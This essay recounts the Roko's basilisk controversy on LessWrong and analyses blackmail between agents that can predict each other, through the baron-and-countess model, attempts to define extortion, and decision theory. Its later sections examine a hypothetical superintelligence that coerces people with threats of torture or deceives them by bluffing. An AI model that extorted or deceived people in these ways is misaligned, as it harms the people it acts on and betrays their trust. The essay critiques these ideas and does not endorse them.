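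The protester denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a $100 fine for driving without a seat belt. A government announces a penalty and drivers adjust to it. Yudkowsky had likewise announced that he would delete dangerous posts and ban people who kept writing them, so the protester argued that a user could announce a penalty for deleting posts. One critic answered that a seat-belt fine is small, falls on the driver who broke the rule, and comes from legislators whom voters can replace. The user's penalty fell on everyone alive, and nobody had authorized the user to impose it.

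The protest had much the same structure as the threat in Roko's post, in that someone committed in advance to a harmful response in order to change another person's behaviour. Yudkowsky ignored it, as he had told readers to ignore threats from superintelligences, and went on deleting.

The protest post was very unpopular, scoring −75 from 101 votes in a listing of posts from 10 December by LessWrong (2010). But some of those who condemned its method agreed with its complaint. One commenter who knew what Yudkowsky had removed thought he was wrong to remove it, but also that the retaliation was insane. Another had tried to follow a thread about academic careers, found large parts of it missing, and could not judge whether the deletions made sense without knowing what had been there. This reader noted that other forums publish rules on what they delete. The next day a user called Bongo asked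 in a new post whether LessWrong should have a public censorship policy.

The deletions also prompted efforts to undo them. waitingforgodel was improving a program that detected missing comments and promised a website that would show posts as moderators deleted them. One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, writing as moderator, had threatened to ban anyone who restored deleted comments.

### Basilisks and information hazards

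The word "basilisk" came from science fiction. In David Langford's 1988 short story "BLIT", researchers have discovered images that kill anyone who sees them by setting off thoughts that a human brain cannot survive. A terrorist called Robbo sprays one of these images, the Parrot, on walls in a mostly Asian district, wearing goggles that scramble his view of it. The police arrest him, and in his cell he starts to recall the fragments he saw through the goggles. His brain puts them together, and he dies.

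A LessWrong user called jimrandomh noticed the resemblance in a comment on Roko's post before it was deleted. Another user, cousin_it, wrote "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011, the earliest use that RationalWiki's editors found. The name began to appear in Google's search trends in late 2012.

Yudkowsky used the story in 2014 to explain his anger. As he remembered it, the villains paint the image on walls and the good characters try to scrub it off. He argued that Roko had acted like the villains, because Roko posted his idea on the public internet even though he believed it might lead future AIs to torture people who had thought of it.

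Roko published the post to persuade SIAI to give up CEV, but as an intern there he could have raised his concern with the staff in private. If the argument was as dangerous as he described, he had little reason to expose every reader of the forum to it.

By 2014 Yudkowsky was calling such ideas "infohazards", short for information hazards. *Information Hazards*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, instructions for making a deadly virus are dangerous because they work, and they can harm people who have never read them.

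LessWrong's users stretched the term to cover ideas that might harm whoever thinks them, which adds two other kinds of harm. First, a false idea can cause real distress. A child who believes there is a monster under the bed loses sleep, and looking under the bed helps. Roko's argument, if it were sound, would cause the second kind of harm. Like the Parrot, it would endanger people only because they had thought of it.

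Suppressing information makes sense for the virus, and would for a basilisk that really worked. It is a bad response to a frightening mistake, because people who are already frightened need to hear why it is a mistake. In his July 2010 comment, Yudkowsky treated Roko's post as both a source of distress and a possible working basilisk, and he chose suppression for both.

### Yudkowsky's case for removal

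In his 2014 account, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. He thought it obvious that an AI with CEV as its goal would not torture anyone, and he dismissed that part of the post as a distraction. But he saw the post as one of many similar ideas involving different AIs and threats. He thought that objections that defeated Roko's version might not defeat all the others, and that somebody might repair a version that had failed.

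He then argued that nobody stood to gain from discussing this family of ideas. The ideas could not cure a disease or help to build a safe AI, and if one of them worked, it could only hurt the people who thought about it. He therefore thought it wrong to push the ideas on readers, however unlikely it was that any of them worked.

A commenter under the protest post similarly argued that thinking about the topic would most likely change nothing but had a tiny chance of doing tremendous harm. The commenter saw no matching chance of tremendous good, because human values are so specific that an accident is unlikely to satisfy them.

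The reasoning can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that some version of the idea is dangerous, *H* the harm that removal would then prevent, *B* the benefit of leaving the discussion up, and *C* the cost of removing it. Removal is the better choice when

*pH* > *B* + *C*.

If *B* and *C* are both zero, any value of *p* above zero is enough, which is why Yudkowsky could call the probability irrelevant. His argument required only that there be nothing to weigh against a small risk, whereas Roko's defence of one-in-a-billion odds needed 10⁵⁰ lives to be at stake.

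The case for deletion is weakest in assuming that discussing the idea had no benefit. The discussion under Roko's post included arguments against the idea that could have reassured people. It might also have helped research. One reader under the protest post, who had not seen the idea, observed that a future AI would probably think of it too, and that it might be better to look for a solution now. The only answer was that this reader had totally misunderstood the situation. In another reply there, Yudkowsky said that this was "not a difficult research problem" and that he needed no help with it. He wrote that he had known about this class of ideas since 2004 or 2005, and had assumed that anyone clever enough to find it would have the sense to keep quiet.

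Removing the post also reduced users' trust and could draw attention to it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had no idea the affair would blow up as it did, so he evidently put *C* close to zero when he acted.

### The 2010 comment beside the 2014 account

Critics have read Yudkowsky's 2010 comment as proof that he believed Roko's argument. Four years later, Yudkowsky said that he had been shocked and indignant, and had failed to make clear that shouting at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

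Much of Yudkowsky's original comment supports his later account. He never says in it that an AI with CEV as its goal would punish donors. He warns about blackmail by "distant superintelligences" in general and treats a Friendly AI as a protector. He proposes leaving any worthwhile acausal trade to the Friendly AI, and suggests that it would probably cancel out the effects of real blackmail so that no superintelligence had a motive to try. He would be unlikely to give it that role if he expected it to do the torturing. The 2010 text also includes his doubts about whether anyone knew enough to be at risk and, in the notice, his hope that the whole thing was false.

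Other parts of Yudkowsky's 2010 comment fit his 2014 account less well. In 2010 he wrote that a person has to be really clever "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened to see someone clever enough to do that and too foolish to keep quiet about it. This most naturally means that Roko had come up with such a thought. By 2014 Yudkowsky was saying that the danger lay in "some unknown variant" of Roko's idea. He had not made that distinction in the earlier comment, and a reader in July 2010 could not have guessed that he thought the post's central claim obviously wrong. By 2014, when the affair was embarrassing him in the press, he also had a strong interest in having the comment read that way.

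Yudkowsky's account of the nightmares also changed. In the July comment, they were the first of his two reasons, and the notice treated psychological damage as a sufficient reason by itself. His long 2014 explanation is about hazards that might turn out to be real and barely mentions distress. In an undated reply under the protest post, he wrote that he had deleted the basilisk "strictly to protect readers" but "didn't realize at the time" that it could do immediate damage to unusually vulnerable people. This is hard to reconcile with the notice, which reported such damage within hours. He may have meant that he first learned of one person's bad dreams and only later of something more serious, which would remove most of the conflict.

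Critics care most about whether Yudkowsky accepted Roko's conclusion about a benevolent AI. His angry 2010 comment does not show that he did, so it is compatible with his 2014 account on this point. But it does show more alarm about the post itself than he later admitted.

### How the ban worked out

The ban failed badly at keeping people from hearing about the argument. It is a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it better known. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit to have an aerial photograph of her house taken off a website drew hundreds of thousands of viewers to the picture. Slate ran an article on Roko's argument in July 2014, and the web comic xkcd referred to it that November. One reader commented in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that Yudkowsky's reaction had spread the idea and tarnished LessWrong,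 and that he could have foreseen both.

Without the ban, readers would probably have voted Roko's post down and forgotten it, though nobody can know. According to RationalWiki, users quite often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and that happened to nearly all of them. Roko's post was also dense with jargon and spent much of its length on a quantum lottery.

The ban's failure is most serious for someone who thinks the danger was real. If each reader of a working basilisk runs the same risk, and Yudkowsky's deletion leads 100,000 people to look up a post that 1,000 would otherwise have read, the expected harm is 100 times larger. That ratio is the same whether the chance that the idea works is one in ten or one in a billion, so a lower chance makes the ban less harmful but can't justify it once it has multiplied the audience.

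The ban also removed the rebuttals. The comments on Roko's post included extensive criticism of his argument, and later discussions that moderators deleted consisted mostly of counterarguments, according to *Roko's basilisk*. Readers who were frightened by the idea could no longer find the replies on the forum where they had come across it. Some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article in response. In the 2014 thread, one user thought Yudkowsky was in no position to complain that people learned of the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had stopped them from learning about it on LessWrong.

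Deleting the post could make the idea more frightening. One commenter under the protest post had not taken Roko's argument seriously in July, but was badly shaken after later reading that Yudkowsky had censored it. The commenter reasoned that the argument might be sound if people whose judgement they respected were so worried. They also blamed much of their distress on long-standing anxiety, depression and isolation, so the ban was at most one cause among several.

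Some readers were grateful for the ban. One who had not seen the post was glad Yudkowsky had hidden it, and resented the protester for raising the chance of coming across it by accident. At least two who had read it wished they hadn't. The ban did some good for people like these as long as it kept the post out of their way, but the arguments about censorship kept reminding them that there was something to look for.

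A more general defence of suppression is that people hear only about its failures. If a moderator removes a dangerous post and nobody notices, there is no scandal and no article about it, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often suppression fails. This is a fair objection to concluding from Roko's basilisk that hiding information never works. The LessWrong wiki article also calls the affair an isolated and unusual incident from which it may not be possible to draw strong conclusions.

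But Yudkowsky publicly denounced the post in capital letters, announced that the subject was forbidden, and left a notice where the text had been. The wiki article quotes Bostrom's advice that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that one should act as though the hazard did not exist. Yudkowsky could have privately asked Roko to take the post down. A commenter under the protest post suggested a milder general rule: put a warning on the material or encode it with rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and recommend therapy to those it upset. Nobody would then have read it by accident, and the counterarguments would have stayed available.

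Yudkowsky came to agree that he had handled it badly. He wrote in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake". Several readers of the 2014 thread gave him credit for the admission, and one thought he should have used Roko's post as a chance to teach. Another, who had idealised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree, was thankful for the episode because it showed that he was human.

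He still held to the principle behind the deletion. In the same year he gave some of his objections to Roko's argument, but he was reluctant to do so because a reader who learned what was wrong with it might find a way to fix it. He wrote that people with expert knowledge of such hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why one fails. He added that he knew of other obstacles to the argument and was keeping them to himself.

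## What counts as blackmail between agents that can predict each other

Yudkowsky was secretive about blackmail after Roko's post, but he had been fairly open about it a few months earlier. He helped Armstrong with *The Blackmail Equation* (10 March 2010), an account of Yudkowsky's workshop model, and then disputed parts of it in the comments. The model shows how a threat can benefit the blackmailer when each side can predict the other. It left readers arguing about how a threat differs from an ordinary offer.

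### The baron and the countess

Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. He can reveal it or keep silent, and she can pay him or refuse. Exposure costs each of them 100 units of utility (a measure of how much someone values an outcome), and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. With the baron's payoff first, the possible outcomes are:

| | Baron reveals | Baron keeps silent |
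| --- | --- | --- |
| Countess pays | −90, −110 | 10, −10 |
| Countess refuses | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

If the baron waits to see whether she pays and then does whatever is best for him, he gets nothing. He is 100 better off staying silent than revealing what he knows, whether or not she has paid. She can foresee this, so she keeps her money.

He does better if he can commit himself beforehand to a tactic, a rule that fixes his response to each of her choices. He has four:

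| Baron's tactic | Countess gets if she pays | Countess gets if she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-blackmail: reveal if she pays, keep silent if she refuses | −110 | 0 | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth: reveal either way | −110 | −100 | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word: keep silent either way | −10 | 0 | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail: keep silent if she pays, reveal if she refuses | −10 | −100 | Pay | 10, −10 |

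Under anti-blackmail, paying exposes her. Under blabbermouth, she would lose her money as well as her secret, and under not-a-word, her secret is safe even if she doesn't pay. Paying 10 saves her from losing 100 only under blackmail. The baron works out her reply to each tactic and picks blackmail, because 10 is the most he can get. She pays, and the affair stays secret.

Armstrong observed that it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt the baron, since he never has to do it. He could add that he will burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, or even switch on an unfriendly AI. But this holds only if the countess is certain to pay. If she refuses with probability *e*, the baron gets 10(1 − *e*) − 100*e* on average, or 10 − 110*e*, so the threat is worth making only if *e* is below 1/11, about 9 percent. Adding the palace to the threat lowers that limit further. One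 commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, because it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do.

### Superior epistemic vantage

The baron wins because he chooses his tactic knowing that she will treat it as fixed. He considers what she would do under each tactic he could use, while she works out which one he has chosen and looks for her best reply. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

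Armstrong also described the pair as two AIs that have exchanged source code. The baron's program tries each of the four tactics on the countess's program and picks the one that gives him the best outcome. Her program runs his until it determines his tactic, then chooses whether to pay. Each predicts the other correctly, but only the baron chooses based on how the other would respond.

The Predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. Its rule for filling box B depends on what the person will do, but the person has to accept that rule and can't counter it with a threat such as "if you use that rule, I will take both boxes."

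The two sides cannot both hold this vantage. If the countess's tactic is never to pay a blackmailer, and the baron takes that as settled, his best reply is to say nothing, and both get 0. But his blackmail works only if she takes *his* tactic as settled and adjusts to it. If both held the vantage, each would have to keep its own tactic fixed while also adjusting it to the other's. Armstrong first explained this by saying that the two programs would simulate each other forever, but he later changed the explanation because only naively written programs get stuck in that loop.

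A third person could also hold the vantage. Armstrong gave the countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who threatens to shoot the baron if he adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth strategy. If the baron has to take this threat as fixed, he leaves the countess alone. A commenter thought the archduke needed no special vantage, as long as he made revealing the affair unacceptable to the baron and let both lovers know it.

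### Whether it matters who commits first

A user called FAWS asked what stops the countess from having already committed never to respond to blackmail. Someone answered that whoever commits first wins. Once the baron has committed, it is too late for her to do so. If all commitments are public, his threat shows that she had not already made one.

Another commenter rejected the idea of committing "first", arguing that a program's source code already determines how it will respond to every threat, so an agent that "makes" a commitment only discovers or announces what it was going to do anyway. To press the point, a participant asked FAWS whether it would matter, in the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, before FAWS had committed to anything. FAWS said it would not, because all that mattered was when one learned about the mugging.

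Much of this disagreement was about words. People make decisions at particular times, and someone may hear a threat before deciding how to treat threats. For two programs that can read each other's code, the timing of their decisions doesn't matter. But that still leaves open which program treats the other as fixed, which determines who gets the 10 units. Yudkowsky later called this moving "logically first".

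Yudkowsky thought Armstrong had made the countess sound more helpless than she was. He said the workshop had shown only that a countess designed in a particular way could be blackmailed. She might decide not to pay, whatever the baron did, and if this sent the baron's program into an endless loop, that was not really her problem. He wrote that the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Someone replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that did this reliably.

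### The missing definition in the dispute over Roko's post

Yudkowsky's rule requires a way to tell threats from offers. The lack of one came up in December 2010, in an argument about Roko's post. A user had suggested that a correct theory of Friendly AI should contain no dangerous ideas. Yudkowsky agreed, at least for this case, writing that Roko's original post "was, in fact, wrong" and that correctly programmed Friendly AIs should not be a threat. The comment supports one point in his 2014 account, because it shows that he publicly rejected Roko's conclusion within five months of the deletion.

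Another user asked how he could be sure, and suggested that perhaps he knew much more decision theory than he had disclosed, or would refuse to accept any theory with consequences as unpalatable as Roko's scenario. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on the forum, said the one flaw he remembered noticing in Roko's argument depended on distinguishing blackmail from other kinds of bargaining, which he did not know how to do formally. He raised the problem in a separate post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), and asked readers to leave powerful AIs out of the discussion.

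The distinction matters because an agent needs to refuse threats without also refusing trades. Nesov wrote that an agent that can't tell them apart would see abstaining from harm as doing good, so a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would count as having given you a present. Armstrong later gave the same reason for his interest in the question, saying he wanted decision theories that let agents resist blackmail but still negotiate.

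The debate used the word "blackmail" loosely. The forum's wiki entry *Blackmail / Extortion*, by Ravid and Arnold, reserves "blackmail" for threats to reveal information about someone and uses "extortion" for any threat made to get something. Nesov and Armstrong mostly used "blackmail" to mean extortion.

### Comparing the threat with a default

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, showed how hard it is to distinguish blackmail from ordinary haggling. Under his tentative definition, a blackmailer commits to an action against their own interest unless the other person does something, and the other person would prefer that the blackmailer had made no such commitment. Threatening to publish letters about an affair fits this definition, but so does selling an object that the owner values at £9 while committing to reject any offer of £10 or less. Turning down £9.50 would cost the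 owner 50p, and the buyer would prefer a more flexible seller, but most people would call this haggling.

Nesov's post had started from a default, which is what happens if the other person does nothing. In blackmail, someone leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for them. In trade, the default is worse for you than the options on offer. A commenter tested this with a bystander who offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. If the bystander does nothing, the child dies, so the offer counts as a trade under this definition, but to most people it feels like blackmail. Treating rescue as the default makes the offer blackmail, but only by putting a moral judgement into the definition.

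Nesov also questioned why you should compare your options with the default, which is no longer available once someone has threatened you. You might as well compare them with a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion, gives you $1,000. He suspected that "blackmail" was only a name for the feeling that you should not cooperate, which came from mental processes nobody understood. If so, advice not to respond to blackmail relies mostly on that feeling to determine what counts as blackmail.

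Richard Kennaway, replying to Armstrong, thought this made a simple matter difficult. He took the baseline to be an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. A blackmailer removes that state as an option, while a shopkeeper leaves it available and adds another. Nesov's counterexample was a landslide that is already heading for your uninsured house when the negotiation begins, and a neighbour who can stop it but wants money. If the baseline is the house still standing, paying and losing the house are both losses and the neighbour looks like a blackmailer, but if the baseline is the ruin that was already coming, the neighbour is selling a rescue.

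Custom often sets the baseline. In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, where Armstrong collected test cases, one user imagined a couple dividing the chores. If neither has a fixed job, "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry" is a fair offer. But if one partner always does the laundry and threatens to stop unless the other does the dishes, that sounds like blackmail.

Armstrong's most precise definition, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, also relies on a default. It sets four conditions:

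- The victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

If the default is silence and no payment, the baron meets all four conditions, because he gains 10 and she loses 10 if she surrenders, and each loses 100 if he exposes her. The MacGuffin's owner doesn't meet them if the default is no sale, because a rejected buyer is no worse off than before. But if the default is a sale at £9.50, the owner meets all four, because a higher price is worse for the buyer and no sale is worse for both. The two versions of the sale have the same payoffs and differ only in the default.

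In Armstrong's hardest case, the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides disagreed about what the default was. The Americans thought it was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought it allowed countries to station missiles with their allies, as the United States did in Turkey. Each could therefore regard the other as the extorter. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* concludes that extortion and brinkmanship (risking disaster until the other side yields) were essentially the same thing for the Cold War superpowers, whose contest had no clear default.

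### Asking what the threat is for

Some commenters avoided having to choose a default by looking at the threatener's motive. They asked what the threatener would do if they thought the other side could not respond to incentives. In one of Armstrong's test cases, a carmaker has agreed to build a car for £100, under a contract that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The carmaker threatens to paint the car green, which the buyer dislikes, unless the buyer pays £10 more. A commenter called this blackmail because the carmaker would have no reason to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Yudkowsky proposed much the same test for the letters, and wanted a definition that did not mention precommitment.

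The rock test gives the wrong answer for someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. This person would blow up a rock's car too, so the demand counts as an offer of trade under the test. A commenter on Nesov's post noticed a worse problem, which is that an agent that knew others used this test would have an incentive to become sadistic so that its threats would pass as offers. Armstrong's test-case thread also raised the case of a rock that automatically replies, "please don't, I'll offer £10". He thought deciding what counts as a rock was as hard as deciding what counts as the default.

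A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* brought up the philosopher Derek Parfit's narrower definition, in which a threat is a claim that, if the other person acts in a certain way, one will do something that would leave both sides worse off. The baron's threat to publish the letters fits this definition if publishing them would hurt him too. But suppose a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for the letters, and he offers them to the countess for $50,000. He would gain by publishing, so this is not a threat in Parfit's sense, though people would ordinarily call it blackmail. The commenter who described this case thought the narrow definition might still be more useful in game theory. A known policy of refusing to pay could discourage a baron who would lose by publishing, but not one who could sell the letters to a tabloid.

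In the comments, Nesov offered a "current guess" based on counterfactual mugging, in which an agent gives up $100 in the actual world to do better in a possible one. Someone who resists blackmail also accepts a loss in the actual world, but does so to make that world less probable. By refusing, the countess loses 100 when she could have lost 10, in the hope that barons will threaten her less often. Armstrong replied that the description fits the blackmailer equally well. A man who threatens a nuclear war that would kill him too also commits himself to a terrible outcome to make it less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer has an option the victim lacks, since he can choose not to threaten anyone. Armstrong asked for a toy model, but Nesov did not supply one.

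During that month's protest over deleted comments, waitingforgodel argued that blackmail is a game played once, whereas laws permanently change everyone's incentives. But a baron who keeps copies of the letters and asks for money every month is playing a repeated game, and he is still a blackmailer. In comments on Nesov's post, other users suggested that a threat is blackmail unless social convention makes it legitimate. That definition excludes fines and prison sentences, but it would make a civil rights boycott blackmail in any town whose conventions favoured segregation.

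### Blackmail as an unfair division

In the comments on Armstrong's 2013 post, Oscar Cunningham treated both of Armstrong's examples as problems of division. If the MacGuffin is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer, a sale creates £991 for them to share. Keeping an affair secret also creates something to share, which with the baron's numbers is 100 for each lover, or 200 in all. The division both would expect without discussing it is that he keeps quiet for nothing and each has 100. Paying him changes this to 110 for him and 90 for the other lover. On this view, refusing blackmail is one case of insisting on a fair share.

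Another user, wedrifid, compared this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Wedrifid suggested that deciding to reject a split feels like calling the proposal blackmail. Nesov thought this answered his question satisfactorily. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise treats extortion and bargaining over gains from trade as having the same payoff structure, and attributes their differences to other factors, such as what a threat signals to other people.

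This account works well for the letters because nearly everyone agrees on the fair division. It helps less with Armstrong's next example, in which the owner of a bauble that will save a civilisation from destruction rejects any price below 99.9 percent of the civilisation's value. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade and admitted that nobody had a general solution. He thought that if half was the natural fair price, the rational policy might be to refuse anything much above it. He was unsure whether a finished theory would treat this and blackmail as the same problem.

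A user in the December 2010 discussion doubted that there was a distinction to find. The user suspected that Nesov wanted a definition that would make it rational to resist blackmail and therefore irrational to attempt it, and wrote that "the universe is not so accomodating". The user saw nothing in game theory that distinguished threats to make someone worse off than the status quo from other threats. The status quo itself was easy to define, as the result of the same game when the players care nothing about later rewards or retaliation. For the baron and countess, the status quo is silence and no payment. But in another of Armstrong's cases, one person has all the water, another has all the food, and both will die unless they trade. If the status quo is that both die, then demanding everything the other person owns in return for a drink counts as a trade.

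Roko's scenario is much easier to classify than the bauble or the missiles. Donors are worse off than if the AI had left them alone, whether they give up all their disposable income or the AI punishes them. The scenario also counts as blackmail under the rock test, because the AI would have no reason to punish someone who could not respond to the threat. A reader in 2010 could therefore recognise the threat as blackmail without a general definition. Nesov needed one because he wanted to know whether decision theory could show that Roko was wrong. A formal agent has only the options and their payoffs to work from, and these can have the same structure for the baron's letters and the MacGuffin.

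## Would the AI have a reason to carry out the punishment?

The most common objection to Roko's argument is that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. By the time it could punish anyone, the people it wanted to influence would already have donated their money or kept it. Torturing them would use up resources without bringing in any more donations from 2010. *Roko's basilisk* points out that the usual reasons for punishing people, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, don't seem to apply. The remaining motive, revenge, would be odd for a purely logical machine.

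In his 2014 statement on Reddit, Yudkowsky called the AI's lack of a reason to carry out the punishment the most blatant obstacle to the argument. He added that this objection isn't enough on its own, because whether the AI has a reason depends on its decision theory.

### An AI that follows causal decision theory

If the AI follows causal decision theory (CDT), the objection is decisive. Punishing someone who gave nothing would use resources and could not change what people donated in 2010, so the AI would spare them. It would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. Anyone who knows that the AI follows CDT can work this out in advance and has no reason to fear punishment.

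Every decision theory recommends precommitting in time. A CDT agent that could rewrite its own program would therefore have a reason to make itself take one box, but only for predictions that nobody has made yet. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how an AI should make decisions, considers agents that do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin in their future and badly in ones that began in their past. The paper treats this as a fault in CDT, but it would protect the donors of 2010, because they made their decisions before the AI existed.

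The threat therefore works only if the AI follows a logical decision theory for some other reason. The assumptions that RationalWiki's editors find doubtful include the claim that TDT is so obviously correct that any Friendly superintelligence would adopt it. In one LessWrong discussion, a user suggested that an AI would have learnt TDT by the time it became superintelligent, and another replied that learning about a theory does not mean following it. Schwarz, who thinks it rational to take both boxes even when they are transparent, would not see switching to such a theory as an improvement. But an AI's builders could also choose its decision theory. Yudkowsky had developed TDT with AI in mind, so Roko's readers could not dismiss this possibility.

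### Alice and Bob

LessWrong users explain how the threat might work with the example of two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, and Bob is a program that will run later. He will produce things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read Bob's program and is certain that he will one day exist. She therefore knows in advance what he will do, and it seems she has to pay.

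If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see from his program that he won't waste resources rewarding or punishing a decision she has already made, so she keeps her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he takes into account that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head. He supposes that if he decides to punish her for leaving nothing, her copy gives the same output and she pays, whereas if he decides to leave her alone, her copy gives that output and she doesn't. Their choices are linked like those of two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, even though Alice makes hers years earlier.

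Suppose Alice refuses anyway, and Bob finds out. A UDT agent whose best policy was to punish would still punish her, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging. A TDT agent may decide that it has nothing left to gain. UDT therefore seems to suit Roko's argument better, although people usually discuss the basilisk in terms of TDT.

The example gives Alice perfect knowledge of Bob's program and complete certainty that he will exist. No donor in 2010 had either.

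### When a policy of punishing would pay

A small calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows when an agent like Bob would benefit from a policy of punishing. Suppose a person will give nothing unless the AI has such a policy. If it does, and the person knows it, they comply with probability *p*. Compliance is worth *G* to the AI, and punishing someone who refuses costs it *c*. On average, the policy gains the AI

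*pG* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is more than zero only if

*p* > *c*/(*G* + *c*).

With *G* = 10 and *c* = 1, the AI benefits from the policy if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. If half of all people would comply, the AI gains 4.5 per person on average. A CDT agent ignores the gain from compliance, because nothing it does now can affect whether people complied, so it counts only the loss from carrying out the punishment.

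An AI that cares about people has to count the victim's suffering in *c*, along with the computing power. If that raises *c* to 1,000 while *G* stays at 10, the threshold for *p* rises from 1/11 to just over 99 percent.

The value of *G* is also debatable. Roko, who had 10⁵⁰ lives in mind, would have put it very high. The science fiction writer Charles Stross thought that people alive today might have only an indirect part in creating the AI, since it could develop from a simple "seed" program that repeatedly improves itself. He likened blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child (quoted in *Roko's basilisk*).

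### Bluffing

The calculation assumes that people know the AI's real policy. If they can't tell an AI that punishes from one that is bluffing, the bluffer gets just as much compliance without using any resources on punishment. In the example where half of all people comply, the punisher gains 4.5 per person and the bluffer gains 5. The difference is (1 − *p*)*c*, so bluffing is better unless everyone complies. In that case there is no one to punish, and both policies gain the same amount.

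Yudkowsky made this point in 2014. He compared the threat to a prisoner's dilemma in which the AI defects by letting people believe that it will torture them and then not doing so. The AI would like that outcome best, but someone who understands this has no reason to believe the threat. If nobody believes it, *p* falls to zero, and bluffing gains nothing either.

The objection led to an argument in the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a post that the LessWrong user RobbBB published in October 2015. RobbBB wrote that a superintelligent AI would have many ways to make people expect torture without torturing anyone, and that people who realised this would know the threat was empty. A commenter saw a contradiction, because an AI that could fool people that well would fool them into believing the threat. The reply was that the AI could deceive people only once it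 existed, and that before then they have only their own crude idea of it, which has no superhuman power to deceive them.

Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that an AI that bluffs behaves like someone who takes both boxes, because it wants the rewards of a prediction that it then falsifies. But Roko's argument starts from an AI that takes only one box. If it would leave $1,000 behind so that a Predictor fills box B, it should also be willing to spend resources on punishments so that donors take its threat seriously.

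RobbBB replied that even an agent that takes one box would prefer to fool the Predictor and take both. It doesn't try because Newcomb's problem stipulates that nobody can fool the Predictor. Roko's scenario doesn't guarantee that donors can predict the AI that reliably. If they could, the commenter would be right, but otherwise the AI has no reason to do more than bluff.

### What the victim would have to know

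Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth," including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. Two AIs that knew a great deal about each other and badly wanted to cooperate might find a way to trust each other, but he saw no reason for a human to make that effort when it would only give a blackmailer a motive.

He had made a similar point that July in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which RationalWiki's editors quote. He compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Even if the rest of the argument were right, he wrote, a person would need to know about the monster Cthulhu in some detail before it tried to eat their soul.

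The same editors compare a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. People predict one another fairly well by using their own minds as a guide, but that doesn't work for a machine that thinks differently. Even ordinary machines are hard to simulate mentally. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, held the entire design of the Apple II computer in his head, yet he still needed a real machine to write code for it. Someone who thinks they are modelling a superintelligence is probably telling themselves a story based on their own fears.

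Mitchell Porter, who commented on the affair on LessWrong and Reddit, invented a comic example in which Tom Carmody of New York daydreams about an evil AI called Egbert. Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert does exist, in a place Tom can never reach, and has decided to simulate a man who happens to imagine an AI just like it. Tom takes his daydream seriously and buys the books.

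Tom's idea of Egbert is accurate, but only by luck. He would have had the same daydream if Egbert had no interest in puppies, so Egbert gains nothing by actually torturing them. To include this in the calculation, let *q* be the probability that a person complies when the AI's real policy is *not* to punish. Punishing is then better for the AI only if

(*p* − *q*)*G* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The earlier calculation set *q* at zero. But *p* equals *q* for Tom and anyone else who would be equally frightened whatever the AI's policy. The left side is then zero, so punishing them cannot be better than leaving them alone, however much the AI values their help.

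### Whether a rough guess is enough

The best reply is that a prediction can be useful without being very accurate. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box win more on average even if the Predictor does only slightly better than a coin toss. In the 2015 discussion, a commenter argued that two agents whose reasoning is 90 percent similar can have good reason to cooperate if they stand to gain enough. If the stakes are high enough, it can even be worth cooperating just to reduce the other player's chance of defecting from 100 percent to 99 percent. The commenter also denied that reading another agent's source code was special, because code is unusually good evidence of what an agent will do, but other signs, such as a blush, are evidence too.

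Oesterheld has explored a similar idea, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two players are similar enough, either can make the other more likely to cooperate by cooperating itself. Oesterheld applies this to civilisations in other parts of a very large universe, where neither side could observe the other. He writes about cooperation that benefits both sides, but his argument doesn't require either player to have read the other's program.

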